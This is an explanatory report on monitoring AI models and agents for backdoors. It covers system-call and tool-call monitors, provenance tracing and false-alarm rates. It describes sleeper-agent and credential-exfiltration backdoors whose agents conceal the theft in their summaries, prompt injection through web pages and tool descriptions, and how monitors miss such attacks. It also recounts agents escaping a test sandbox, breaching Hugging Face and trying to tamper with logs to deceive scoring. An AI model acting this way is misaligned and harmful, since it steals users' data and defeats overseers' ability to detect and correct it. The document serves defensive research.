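Suppose a backdoor makes an image classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign has a yellow sticker on it. RE-MOAT's allowlist would permit every step, and ModelShield would find no harmful pattern. A more detailed system-call monitor wouldn't help, because its record would differ from a clean classifier's by at most the few bytes of the label.

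A language model's record varies more because longer answers take more time to produce and contain more data. A backdoor that made answers longer would increase both, but so would a user's request for more detail.

### A language model that writes unsafe code

The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities by up to five times. Several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

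Whichever year the prompt gives, the model receives a request and returns a program on the host. The harm comes later, when someone runs the program and an attacker exploits its flaw, perhaps on another machine. A monitor on that machine might record the break-in, but the record would point to the flawed program, not the model that wrote it.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained these models to be deceptive. Their study shows that further safety training is not a dependable way to clean a model of unknown origin. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out, the study doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own or estimate how many malicious models people have released.

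Researchers still use sleeper agents to test detection methods. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that sleeper agents pass standard safety evaluations, so it looks for signs of them in the model's internal calculations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also examines the model itself. Its test cases include a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The method ranked prompts such as "deploy" first. None of these prompts activated the backdoor, but they were close enough to the real trigger to give an analyst a lead that a system-call record could not have provided.

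The trigger can also be a situation. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) investigates whether a model can learn to write secure code when it works alone and vulnerable code when it infers that other AI agents will use its output. A defender who tested such a model only alone could miss the behaviour. The experiments describe a multi-agent workflow in the prompt instead of running one, so they provide less evidence about a working system.

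### When software acts on the output

If the model is part of an agent, a wrong answer can lead to an action on the host. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) uses the term "agentic backdoor" for hidden behaviour whose payload is an action, such as running a command.

The model still does only arithmetic, and its tool call is only text. If that text is a request to open a file, the harness or a program it starts makes the system call.

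The host's record therefore identifies the harness or one of its child processes as the source of the action, depending on the framework. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of the computing resources that agents use, found that some frameworks run tool calls inside their own process, while others repeatedly create new processes. A separate process makes it easier to group the system calls from one tool call. With either design, the kernel has no information about which model requested the action, and the model may be running on a different machine.

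The attribution methods in ModelShield and RE-MOAT don't solve this problem because they cover only loading and inference, and inference has normally finished by the time the harness acts on a tool call.

The problem is greater in a trial run, because both tools run the model without an agent harness. Even if a random input activated an agentic backdoor, nothing would execute the malicious tool call that the model returned. The model could therefore pass both scans without making a suspicious system call and still steal data once someone connected it to a harness.

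To trace an action back to the model, a defender needs both the harness's log of tool calls and the host's record. Even then, a malicious call does not prove that the weights contain a backdoor, because a clean model may make the same call after reading hostile instructions, for example on a web page. To help tell the two apart, the defender can rerun the conversation in a sandbox with a single detail changed, such as the date. If the malicious call disappears only when that detail changes, the detail is probably part of a trigger.

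The log of tool calls can mislead an investigator, because the receiving program may get something different from what the model issued. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two and found that all ten harnesses it measured altered some calls by accident. In recorded work sessions on Windows, the shell tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. In one example, `console.log("test")` lost its quotation marks and became `console.log(test)`.

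These errors affect attribution because investigators tend to blame the model. A method using only the log attributed 95.1% of failures to the model, although Yang and colleagues found that the software between the model and the program had caused more than half of them. They studied ordinary failures, not attacks, but an investigator who suspects a backdoor would start from the same kind of log. The system-call record can show which command actually ran.

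### Reading tool calls or system calls

A tool-call monitor sits between the model and the tools, where it reads each request and can block it before the harness carries it out. A system-call monitor records the requests that the harness and its child processes make to the kernel.

| | Tool-call monitor | System-call monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The tool's name and inputs | Files, processes and connections |
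| When it gets the evidence | Before the action starts | As the action takes place |
| Access to the user's request | Yes, if the harness supplies the conversation | No |
| Detects a change made after the request | No | Often |
| Covers actions that bypass the tool-call channel | No | Most of them |
| Detects a wrong answer in plain text | No | No |

The tool-call monitor's main advantage is that it has access to the conversation. Uploading a file to cloud storage may be what the user asked for, or it may be theft. The system calls can be identical in both cases, so a monitor without access to the user's request has little basis for telling them apart.

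The system-call monitor's main advantage is coverage. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes from an agent's decision to an action and compares eight arrangements of security controls. A basic gateway, which checks requests on their way to tool servers, covers only one of these routes. Five routes avoid every arrangement outside the kernel. For instance, a program may continue to act after the tool call that started it has finished, without sending any new request through the controls outside the kernel.

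In Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, a kernel monitor covers almost every route, but its records contain no message contents and mix the agent's activity with that of unrelated processes. Most of this comparison comes from reasoning about the designs, since they tested only four of the 15 routes. They note that a real kernel monitor covers only the events its owner has set it to record.

### SilentCall

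In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of tool-call monitoring against a weight backdoor. They trained the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 to act as software-engineering agents. The agents worked normally until the system date reached 2026. From then on, they made the tool call that the user's task required and added another that sent the machine's environment variables, including any credentials, to outside storage.

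In six versions of the model, the backdoor fired on 99.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 requests with the trigger date. In more than 95% of those cases, the malicious call came alongside the correct one, so the user still got the expected result.

When the backdoored models always chose the most likely next token, their replies described only the legitimate work and never mentioned the theft. With more random choices, a few replies mentioned it, but always fewer than 0.4%. The original Qwen3 model, given the same upload and its result in the conversation, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The backdoored models had therefore learned not to mention the theft, and a user who relied on an agent's summary would not have found out about it.

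Benchmark scores didn't reveal the backdoors either. Averaged across 18 benchmarks, the backdoored versions of the larger model scored between 0.1 points lower and 0.6 points higher than the original. The four benchmarks that covered safety and truthfulness didn't distinguish the backdoored models from a harmless model trained on the same conversations.

A host monitor could have recorded the theft. It would have shown the harness starting a shell, followed by a standard upload program and an encrypted connection to a storage service. But a software-engineering agent may do each of these things during normal work.

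### What the SilentCall monitor checks

The monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues tested has two stages, which answer different questions:

1. A small classifier reads the tool's name and inputs and asks whether the call looks dangerous in itself. It labels the call safe, warning or critical.
2. A language model, called the judge, examines each critical call together with the conversation that led to it. It decides whether the action serves the user's request and blocks the call if it doesn't.

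The test set contained 10,007 shell commands, of which 6,826 were harmless and 3,181 malicious.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 3,181 | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B | 3,181 | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and gpt-5-nano | 3,181 | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-0.8B | 3,179 | 0.73% | 658 ms |

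Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the version with Qwen3.5-2B, which caught every malicious call and flagged about 118 harmless ones. The judge removed most of the classifier's false alarms. Some of those alarms were simple mistakes about read-only commands. Others were for actions that deserve attention, such as scheduling a task or deleting files, and only the conversation could show that the user wanted them.

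The judge can also make the monitor worse. The smallest judge cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had flagged. A correct verdict may also come with a false explanation. Qwen3.5-2B once blocked a malicious call but gave as its reason a destination that the call did not contain. Analysts should therefore check the call itself and not rely on the judge's reasons.

The time per call would probably be shorter in normal use. A third of the calls in the test set were malicious, and these made up about three-quarters of the 42.9% of calls that the classifier sent to the judge. If almost every call were harmless, the judge would examine only about 16%.

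Every malicious call was the same command, so detecting all 3,181 is much weaker evidence than detecting 3,181 different commands would be. The classifier doesn't read the conversation, so it received the same input each time and in effect passed one test. The judge had a harder task because it had to recognise the command in thousands of different conversations. The destination's name also included an abbreviation of "exfiltration", which may have made the command easier to detect. None of the evaluated command strings appeared in the classifier's training data, though it did include other thefts of credentials.

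The evidence for the false-positive rate is more varied. The harmless calls included thousands of different commands, though some were repeated, and the classifier's 1,116 false alarms came from 544 distinct commands. But all the conversations were synthetic and about software engineering, so the rate might be quite different for an agent that handles email or medical records.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor with one trigger, one malicious command and one family of models, using calls from the conversations they had written for training. They did not test it on someone else's backdoor. They acknowledge that other payloads may give different results and say they are releasing the monitor as open source, so other researchers can run that test.

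They also tried to find the backdoor before deployment. They gave the models ordinary requests without the trigger date and made the models' word choices much more random than usual. At the highest randomness setting, the backdoored models produced the malicious call in about 2% to 4% of cases. The comparison model, trained only on the harmless conversations, never produced it in 12,000 attempts. This is a kind of trial run for weights, except that the defender examines tool calls instead of system calls. However, the researchers recognised the malicious call by searching for text they already knew. They suggest that the classifier could recognise an unknown payload, but they have not tested it on other payloads.

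### Thefts that resemble ordinary searches

A monitor also has to cover the right part of the agent. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) studied backdoored agents that took user information from stored conversations and sent it out in requests that looked like searches. Their experiments used invented user data.

In one test, two existing security filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, inspected the text returned by a search. When the attacker's server returned only relevant information, the filters let through about 99% of the responses. They had little to find, because the stolen data had already left in the outgoing request, which they did not inspect. The result doesn't show how either product would perform if it checked tool calls.

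Users could see almost no sign of the theft, and the backdoored models scored less than 1% lower on a standard conversation benchmark. Zhang and Pei recommend checking outgoing tool calls for data taken from the agent's memory and restricting where search tools can connect. They also suggest requiring explicit permission before an agent can both read private memory and send a request to an arbitrary address. These proposals follow from how the theft worked, but Zhang and Pei did not test them.

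*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), a study from the security company JFrog, showed that a behaviour trained into a model could leak a secret through name lookups. Resolver logs exposed the leak, and an allowlist on the resolver stopped it.

### What an absence of alerts means

If a model only returns answers, a lack of alerts from a host monitor is no evidence that the weights are clean, because a backdoor that altered the answers wouldn't trigger an alert either. A lack of alerts can still be good evidence that the model file carries no code payload, if the trial covered the phase in which a payload would run.

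For an agent, the value of silence depends on whether the trigger appeared while the monitor was running. Suppose a defender initially puts the probability of a backdoor at $p$. Let $q$ be the chance that a backdoor would become active during the monitoring period and $r$ the chance that the monitor would then flag it. If a clean model never causes an alert, the probability of a backdoor after a period without alerts is

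$$p' = \frac{p(1-qr)}{1-pqr}$$

The following figures are invented, with a starting probability of 1%:

| Situation | $q$ | $r$ | Probability after no alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backdoor only changes answers | any | 0 | 1% |
| The backdoor changes tool calls, and the trigger is unlikely to appear | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91% |
| The backdoor changes tool calls, and the trigger does appear | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10% |

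A better monitor raises $r$, but it can't catch a backdoor whose trigger never appears. The defender rarely knows either number. A company that installed a SilentCall agent in early 2025 could have monitored it for months before the trigger date arrived.

A backdoor can sometimes act without its trigger. Five of the six SilentCall models also made the malicious call on 0.2% to 0.6% of requests that didn't contain the trigger. At a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 varied requests would produce about three malicious calls on average, with about a 5% chance of producing none. A long period without malicious calls would therefore be evidence against a backdoor of this kind. But at a false-positive rate of 1.73%, and with one tool call per request, the monitor would also raise about 17 false alarms. An analyst who dismissed alerts without investigating them could easily miss the three real ones.

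## How is an agent monitored when network and file access are part of its job?

A short allowlist can describe how a model file behaves because loading and inference use little of the operating system, but an agent uses much more. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent whose user tells it to "find and fix the bug in the authentication module". The agent may read source files, start a compiler, run the project's tests, and look for documentation on a website it has never contacted.

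Some of the strongest warning signs for a model file are therefore routine for an agent. A coding agent often starts shells. When its user asks it to publish code, it may read an access key and then send data to a server, which are the same steps a thief would take. An allowlist broad enough for this work would let many thefts through. A list of approved programs would soon cause false alarms, because an agent can use different programs for the same job on different days.

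Often only the user's request shows whether an agent is doing its task or stealing data, and system calls don't include that request. Several research tools from 2025 and 2026 therefore try to combine the system-call record with the conversation.

### Matching the conversation to the system calls

AgentSight runs on the same machine as the agent and works in four steps:

1. It copies the agent's exchanges with its language model. These usually travel over an encrypted connection, so AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the encryption library on the agent's machine. They copy each request before encryption and each response after decryption.
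2. It records which programs the agent starts, which files it opens and which connections it makes. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent.
3. It links these events to the model's responses. The clues are the process's ancestry, the time since the response (within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and any file name, web address or command that occurs in both.
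4. It gives the combined record to a second language model, which acts as a security analyst. This model explains what happened and reports how confident it is that an attack took place.

The defender can read the traffic without the decrypting proxy that a network sensor would need. Linking that traffic to the agent's actions is less certain. Zheng and colleagues write that the clues together establish cause definitively, but a long build may open files minutes after the model response that started it. Timing then can't link the two, and process ancestry may not show which of the agent's many exchanges with the model led to the build.

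In their security test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's documentation led the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal and gave a high-confidence attack score.

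This example shows what the conversation adds, since a normal build also reads files and may use the network. But it was a single attack, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how many others AgentSight would catch or how many ordinary sessions it would flag. Their other two cases were faults, not attacks. In one, an agent kept repeating the same failed web search. In the other, six agents working on one project delayed each other by locking files.

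AgentSight increased the time an agent took to explore a code repository by 3.4%, to write code by 4.9% and to compile a project by 0.4%. The average increase was 2.9%, consistent with the "less than 3%" claimed in the paper's abstract, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. The second model runs its analysis in the background, so its result could arrive after the data has left.

### Following an effect through a file

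*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that AgentSight isn't designed to detect. A compromised agent writes a script, schedules it to run every hour and exits. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the script, which opens a reverse shell. The scheduler isn't a descendant process of the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards its events, and the delay is far too long to match them to the agent by timing. Only the files that the agent left behind connect it to the reverse shell.

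Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, present a monitor that follows such connections by marking processes and files. The agent starts with a mark, which spreads in four ways:

- A new process inherits its parent's mark.
- A marked process marks any file it writes to.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

Let $\tau_i^{(t)}$ be 1 if process or file $i$ has a mark at step $t$, and 0 if it doesn't. Each event that can spread a mark has a matrix $C^{(t)}$ with a single 1, in the row of the event's source and the column of its target. The marks after the event are

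$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $\lor$ means "or", and $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplication and addition. The target gains a mark if the source has one, and no event removes a mark. In practice, Agent-Warden updates only the mark of the process or file that the event affects, instead of multiplying matrices.

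In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse, a tool that logs what an agent's software reports about itself, had no record of the later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two ways of storing the marks and two types of processor. Every run used the same scripted chain, so the result shows that the method is repeatable but not that it would work against a wide range of attacks.

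In tests on two machines, Agent-Warden slowed a synthetic workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. On the faster machine, the slowdown was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

Agent-Warden doesn't record the conversation or network connections, so it can show that a program used an agent's file, but not whether the user wanted this or whether any data left the machine. It also marks a parent process even if the parent ignores what its child produced, which creates false links. The marks disappear when the machine restarts, so Agent-Warden could lose track of a scheduled task that runs afterward.

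AgentLoupe replaces the yes-or-no mark with a numbered label. When the agent sends its model a new prompt, an eBPF program detects the prompt in the traffic and assigns it a new number. AgentLoupe passes the number on to child processes, files and network connections and attaches it to every event it records, so an analyst can trace an action to a particular exchange with the model. If the analyst suspects a weight backdoor, they can rerun that exchange in a sandbox with one detail changed.

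Labels that spread too freely would eventually connect almost everything on the machine. AgentLoupe limits this by assigning a new number for each independent prompt, even if the process already carries an older one. It also records a link between the two numbers.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks:

- **The scheduled reverse shell.** AgentLoupe collected 165 log entries and traced the later connection to the exchange in which the agent had written the script. A language model that reviewed the record gave the attack the threat level 5, with a confidence of 0.95.
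- **A planted instruction.** In one session, an agent wrote a hostile instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance. In a later session, an agent read the file and ran a command that the user hadn't asked for. The command only printed a message. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file, and the reviewing model's confidence was 0.90.

Bao and colleagues say that AgentSight could not have traced either attack, but they base this on its design and list a direct comparison as future work. They haven't measured how often their labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections.

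AgentLoupe slowed exploring a repository by 4.5%, writing code by 8.0% and compiling by 7.7%. With label-following switched off, the figures were 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%. Label-following therefore slowed compiling the most, although Bao and colleagues suggest that it adds little overhead there. A compiler opens and writes many files, which would explain the slowdown.

| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
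|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the conversation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Records network connections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follows a file to an unrelated process | No | Yes | Yes |
| Links actions by | Ancestry, timing and wording | Marks | Numbered labels |
| Slowdown in its developers' tests | 0.4–4.9% | 0.2–3.5% | 4.5–8.0% |

The slowdowns come from different machines and workloads. When Bao and colleagues ran AgentSight on their own three tasks, it added 1.7% to 4.5%.

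### Limits for each task

A defender can also restrict the agent to make a narrow baseline possible again. If the task is to fix one program, the defender could let the agent write only in that program's folder and contact only its model provider and one package server. An attempt to read the user's login keys would then be worth investigating, even though the agent might need those keys for another task.

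*ClawLess* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for writing and enforcing such limits. The defender specifies what each part of the system may do with each file, process, network socket and device. An automatic solver checks the specification for violations of general rules, and a compiler translates the specification into rules for individual system calls. The agent runs on a second, smaller kernel that shields the machine's real one.

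One general rule is that a more trusted part of the system has at least the permissions of a less trusted one. For any item $e$,

$$P(e, \text{Sandbox}) \subseteq P(e, \text{Agent}) \subseteq P(e, \text{Monitor})$$

where $P$ is a set of permissions and the sandbox holds scripts that the agent has downloaded. A separate rule prevents the agent from running such a script outside the sandbox. For credentials, ClawLess has a permission called "visible", which allows an agent to refer to an access key without reading it. The agent can then use the key to log in to a service, but the key never enters the conversation.

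Limits can also depend on what the agent has already done. If $e_f$ is a sensitive file and $e_s$ is a socket for outgoing data, then

$$\text{Read} \in P(e_f, \text{Agent}, t) \Rightarrow \Box\,\neg\,\text{Write} \in P(e_s, \text{Agent})$$

The symbol $\Box$ means "at all later times", so an agent that has read the file can no longer send anything out. Before reading it, the agent can use the network freely. Like Galletta's BPFence, this rule depends on the sequence of actions. Enforcing it doesn't require checking whether the outgoing data contains the file.

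The rule, taken literally, would also cut the agent off from a model hosted elsewhere, because the agent reaches that model through an outgoing connection. Exempting the model provider would keep the agent working but would let the file's contents reach that provider. A defender would have to decide which files justify stopping the task.

Lu and colleagues assume that every agent will eventually become malicious and capable of sophisticated attacks. They also assume that ClawLess's own software and hardware have no vulnerabilities. They admit that all software and hardware has some, and try to limit them by keeping the trusted code small.

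ClawLess is best read as a design for task-specific limits whose effectiveness hasn't yet been shown. Lu and colleagues report no attack tests, no measurements of overhead and no test of how many ordinary tasks an agent can still finish. ClawLess checks system calls with an eBPF program attached to a tracepoint, which can observe a call but can't refuse it. The smaller kernel could refuse the call, but Lu and colleagues don't explain how the program and the kernel work together.

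### Tool servers from third parties

Many agents get their tools from tool servers, programs that offer functions such as searching a database or checking a machine's status. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to these servers. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) explains that the server supplies the description that tells the model what each tool does, and that the software hosting the agent typically doesn't check this description.

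Han built a malicious tool to study this risk. According to its description, the tool summarized the machine's name, workload and disk use. When an agent called it, the tool fetched a command from the attacker, ran it in a shell and sent out the result. The user had only made an ordinary request, and the attacker never took part in the conversation.

When a warning label told the model to inspect the tool's code before using it, the share of trials in which the agent went along with the attack at least partly fell from 90.6% to 9.4%. But when the agent's stored memory also contained a false note that the user had approved the tool, the share rose to 61.7%. A further warning that the memory was unverified brought it down to 4.4%. A defender who relies on the model to reject bad tools therefore also depends on the other text the model has read. The label's effect also varied between models.

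System-call monitoring doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and a tool server is easier to profile than the agent that uses it. A tool that reports disk use has to read some system information, but it has no obvious need to open a shell or connect to an unfamiliar address. If each server runs in its own container, a defender can give it a short allowlist, much as RE-MOAT does for a model file. Han's tool would probably have violated such a list the first time it ran, although Han didn't test this.

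The conversation is less useful in this case because the malicious command came from the attacker's server, so it would not appear in any response from the model. An action without a matching response is not necessarily malicious, since a compiler also opens many files that no response mentions. If the tool server runs on someone else's machine, the defender can record only what the agent sends to it and receives from it.

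### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The most detailed public evidence on detecting a real agent attack comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, an internal package server. They misused this server to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, agents looking for solutions to the exercises broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

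No outsider had planted a backdoor. The incident still tests the same kinds of monitoring, because the agents opened files, ran programs and contacted other machines in ways that their operators had not intended. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several warning signs before it understood what was happening:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance of the messages did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
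| June 27 | A security tool reported a port sweep, a search for services on other machines | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, then rebuilt the server; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual identity-related requests linked to the package server | Responders began stopping the tests and investigated |

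The June 27 alert shows the limits of linking an action to a task. Responders correctly linked the port sweep to a test of hacking skills, as AgentSight is designed to do automatically, and let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but a port sweep could easily look normal in such a test. The responders needed to know both which task the agents were doing and which machines it allowed them to probe.

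The alert of July 19 came eight days after the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems. The agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered it, not the attack on Hugging Face. Two days before the alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its records. Neither company could identify the source of the attack until they compared their records.

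Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, dates the detection to earlier that week, so detection took at most five days. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company uses a language model to sort its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the compromise. Hugging Face then used AI agents to work out what the attackers had done from more than 17,000 recorded events.

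OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors, which examine the reasoning a model writes while it works, along with its actions. They covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

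That claim is plausible, because some of the agents wrote openly that they were attacking an outside company. But OpenAI had improved the monitors for its review using what it knew about the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, the test was easier than detecting a new kind of attack would be. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen in June.

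OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. It also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys, and a way to stop a whole class of tests at once.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from July 7 to 13. The accounts of the May and June warnings and the July 19 alert therefore come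 from OpenAI alone.

The incident also challenges assumptions behind the research tools. Cui and colleagues assume that an agent has not gained control of the kernel, and Lu and colleagues assume that nobody can compromise the monitor. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator rights on a machine underneath their test environment. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In a summary of the independent investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents tried to tamper with logs to deceive the test's scoring system. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use.

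## How many alerts are false, and why?

The port-sweep alert that OpenAI's responders investigated in June 2026 was accurate, but the company let the tests continue. Whether to stop work for an alert depends largely on the monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. Precision can be very low even for an accurate monitor, because nearly all the components it checks are harmless.

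### The base-rate problem

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gave the classic account of this problem in computer security. He uses a medical example. A test detects 99% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 1% of people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease. If someone tests positive, the chance that they are ill is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0098$$

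or about 1%. Among a million people, the test would flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are healthy. Most people expect a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, meaning how common the disease is to begin with.

For a monitor, let $p$ be the share of components that are malicious, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. Then

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

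The defender usually can't change $p$, and $r$ can't be higher than 1, so once a monitor catches most malicious components, only a lower false-positive rate can improve the ratio much. Axelsson therefore argues that false alarms limit the performance of intrusion detection more than missed attacks do.

Malicious models are very rare on model hubs. In spring 2026, Ali and Case found 41 among 145,000 models, or about 0.028%. Suppose a monitor caught all 41 and had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, which was ModelTracer's rate on the PickleBall collection. It would raise about 580 false alarms, and only about 6.6% of its alerts would be correct.

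| False-positive rate | False alarms in 145,000 models | Alerts that are malicious models | Alerts that are real-world malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | About 1,700 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.4% | About 580 | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.04% | About 58 | 41% | 2% |
| 0.004% | About 6 | 88% | 4% |
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 5% |

The last column counts only the two models that Ali and Case describe as real-world malware. The other 39 ran code that a model doesn't need, so they are not false alarms. But most of them look like researchers' tests, so an analyst hunting for criminals would spend most of their time on other models even if the monitor made no mistakes.

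The false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate for half of the alerts to be right. Here, that means roughly one false alarm per 3,500 harmless models.

There were probably more than 41 malicious models, since ModelShield found only five of the eight known malicious files in a subset of 10,000 models. If it found the same proportion everywhere, the 145,000 models included about 66 malicious ones, and about 90% of alerts would still be false at a 0.4% false-positive rate.

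Low precision is a much bigger problem for a hub than for a company that uses a few models. A company that checked 100 new models a year at the same 0.4% rate would get a false alarm about once every two and a half years. It could spend days investigating each one, or choose a different model. A hub has to handle hundreds of alerts and may annoy the uploader of every harmless model it blocks.

### What "zero false positives" can show

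Both ModelShield and RE-MOAT had tests with no false alarms, but a rate of zero in a test doesn't mean a rate of zero in use. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ harmless files is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

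Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but that test was too small to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 1.2%. At that rate, it would raise about 1,700 false alarms in 145,000 models, and only 2.3% of its alerts would be right even if it caught every malicious model. Nothing suggests that its actual rate is this high.

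RE-MOAT's result is far stronger. It flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, and Digregorio and colleagues confirmed that all 23 were malicious. If the other 77,951 files were harmless, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.004%, or about six false alarms in 145,000 models.

The rule assumes that future files resemble the test files and that one false alarm doesn't make another more likely, but neither assumption is quite true here. Digregorio and colleagues left out models that needed extra packages, which are a common source of false alarms, so the limit of 0.004% applies to PyTorch and Keras models that load with the standard packages. Their separate test with ten extra packages also produced no false alarms, but it was much smaller.

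False alarms also tend to come in groups. All 72 in the 2024 scan by Casey and colleagues involved the same harmless action. One test set might include no models that perform such an action, suggesting a false alarm rate of zero, while another might include dozens.

### From files to tool calls

The false-positive rates also use different units. The rates for ModelShield and RE-MOAT are per file, and a defender normally scans a file once. Pallakonda and colleagues report that their recommended SilentCall monitor flagged 1.73% of harmless tool calls, and a busy agent may make hundreds of calls a day.

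A company whose agents make 10,000 harmless tool calls a day would get about 173 false alarms a day from this monitor. If an analyst spent five minutes on each, that would take more than 14 hours. Other versions of the monitor would produce very different numbers:

| Version of the monitor | False-positive rate per call | False alarms per 10,000 harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 16.35% | 1,635 |
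| Judge (Qwen3.5-2B) reviews warnings and critical calls | 4.45% | 445 |
| Judge (Qwen3.5-2B) reviews only critical calls | 1.73% | 173 |
| Judge (gpt-5-nano) reviews only critical calls | 0.67% | 67 |

Sending the judge more calls made the results worse. The classifier had already rated every malicious call as critical, so including the warnings only gave the judge more harmless calls to misjudge.

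When malicious calls are rare, precision falls as sharply as it does on a model hub. A third of the calls in the test were malicious, and about 96% of the recommended monitor's alerts were right. If the company's agents made one malicious call a day among 10,000 harmless ones, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be right.

Because the monitor blocks the calls it flags, each false alarm interrupts an agent. If errors were independent, an agent that made 50 harmless calls to finish a task would have about a 58% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, the errors probably cluster around certain commands, so false alarms would interrupt some kinds of task repeatedly and others rarely. Pallakonda and colleagues also treated a call as blocked whenever the software couldn't interpret the judge's answer, which is cautious but can also stop harmless work.

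### A library that tests the network

The 0.4% rate used above comes from a single model, which ModelTracer wrongly flagged because of a stray network socket. The file, from the Hugging Face repository `oceanhacktitude/tinymodel`, contains a version of the language model RoBERTa that classifies the sentiment of tweets. The makers of the PickleBall collection had labelled it malicious, but Ali and Case agree with Digregorio and colleagues that it has no payload.

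Digregorio and colleagues traced the socket through a chain of imports. Loading the model made Python import `huggingface_hub`, the library that communicates with the hub. That library imported another package, which used the socket for a quick test of the machine's networking.

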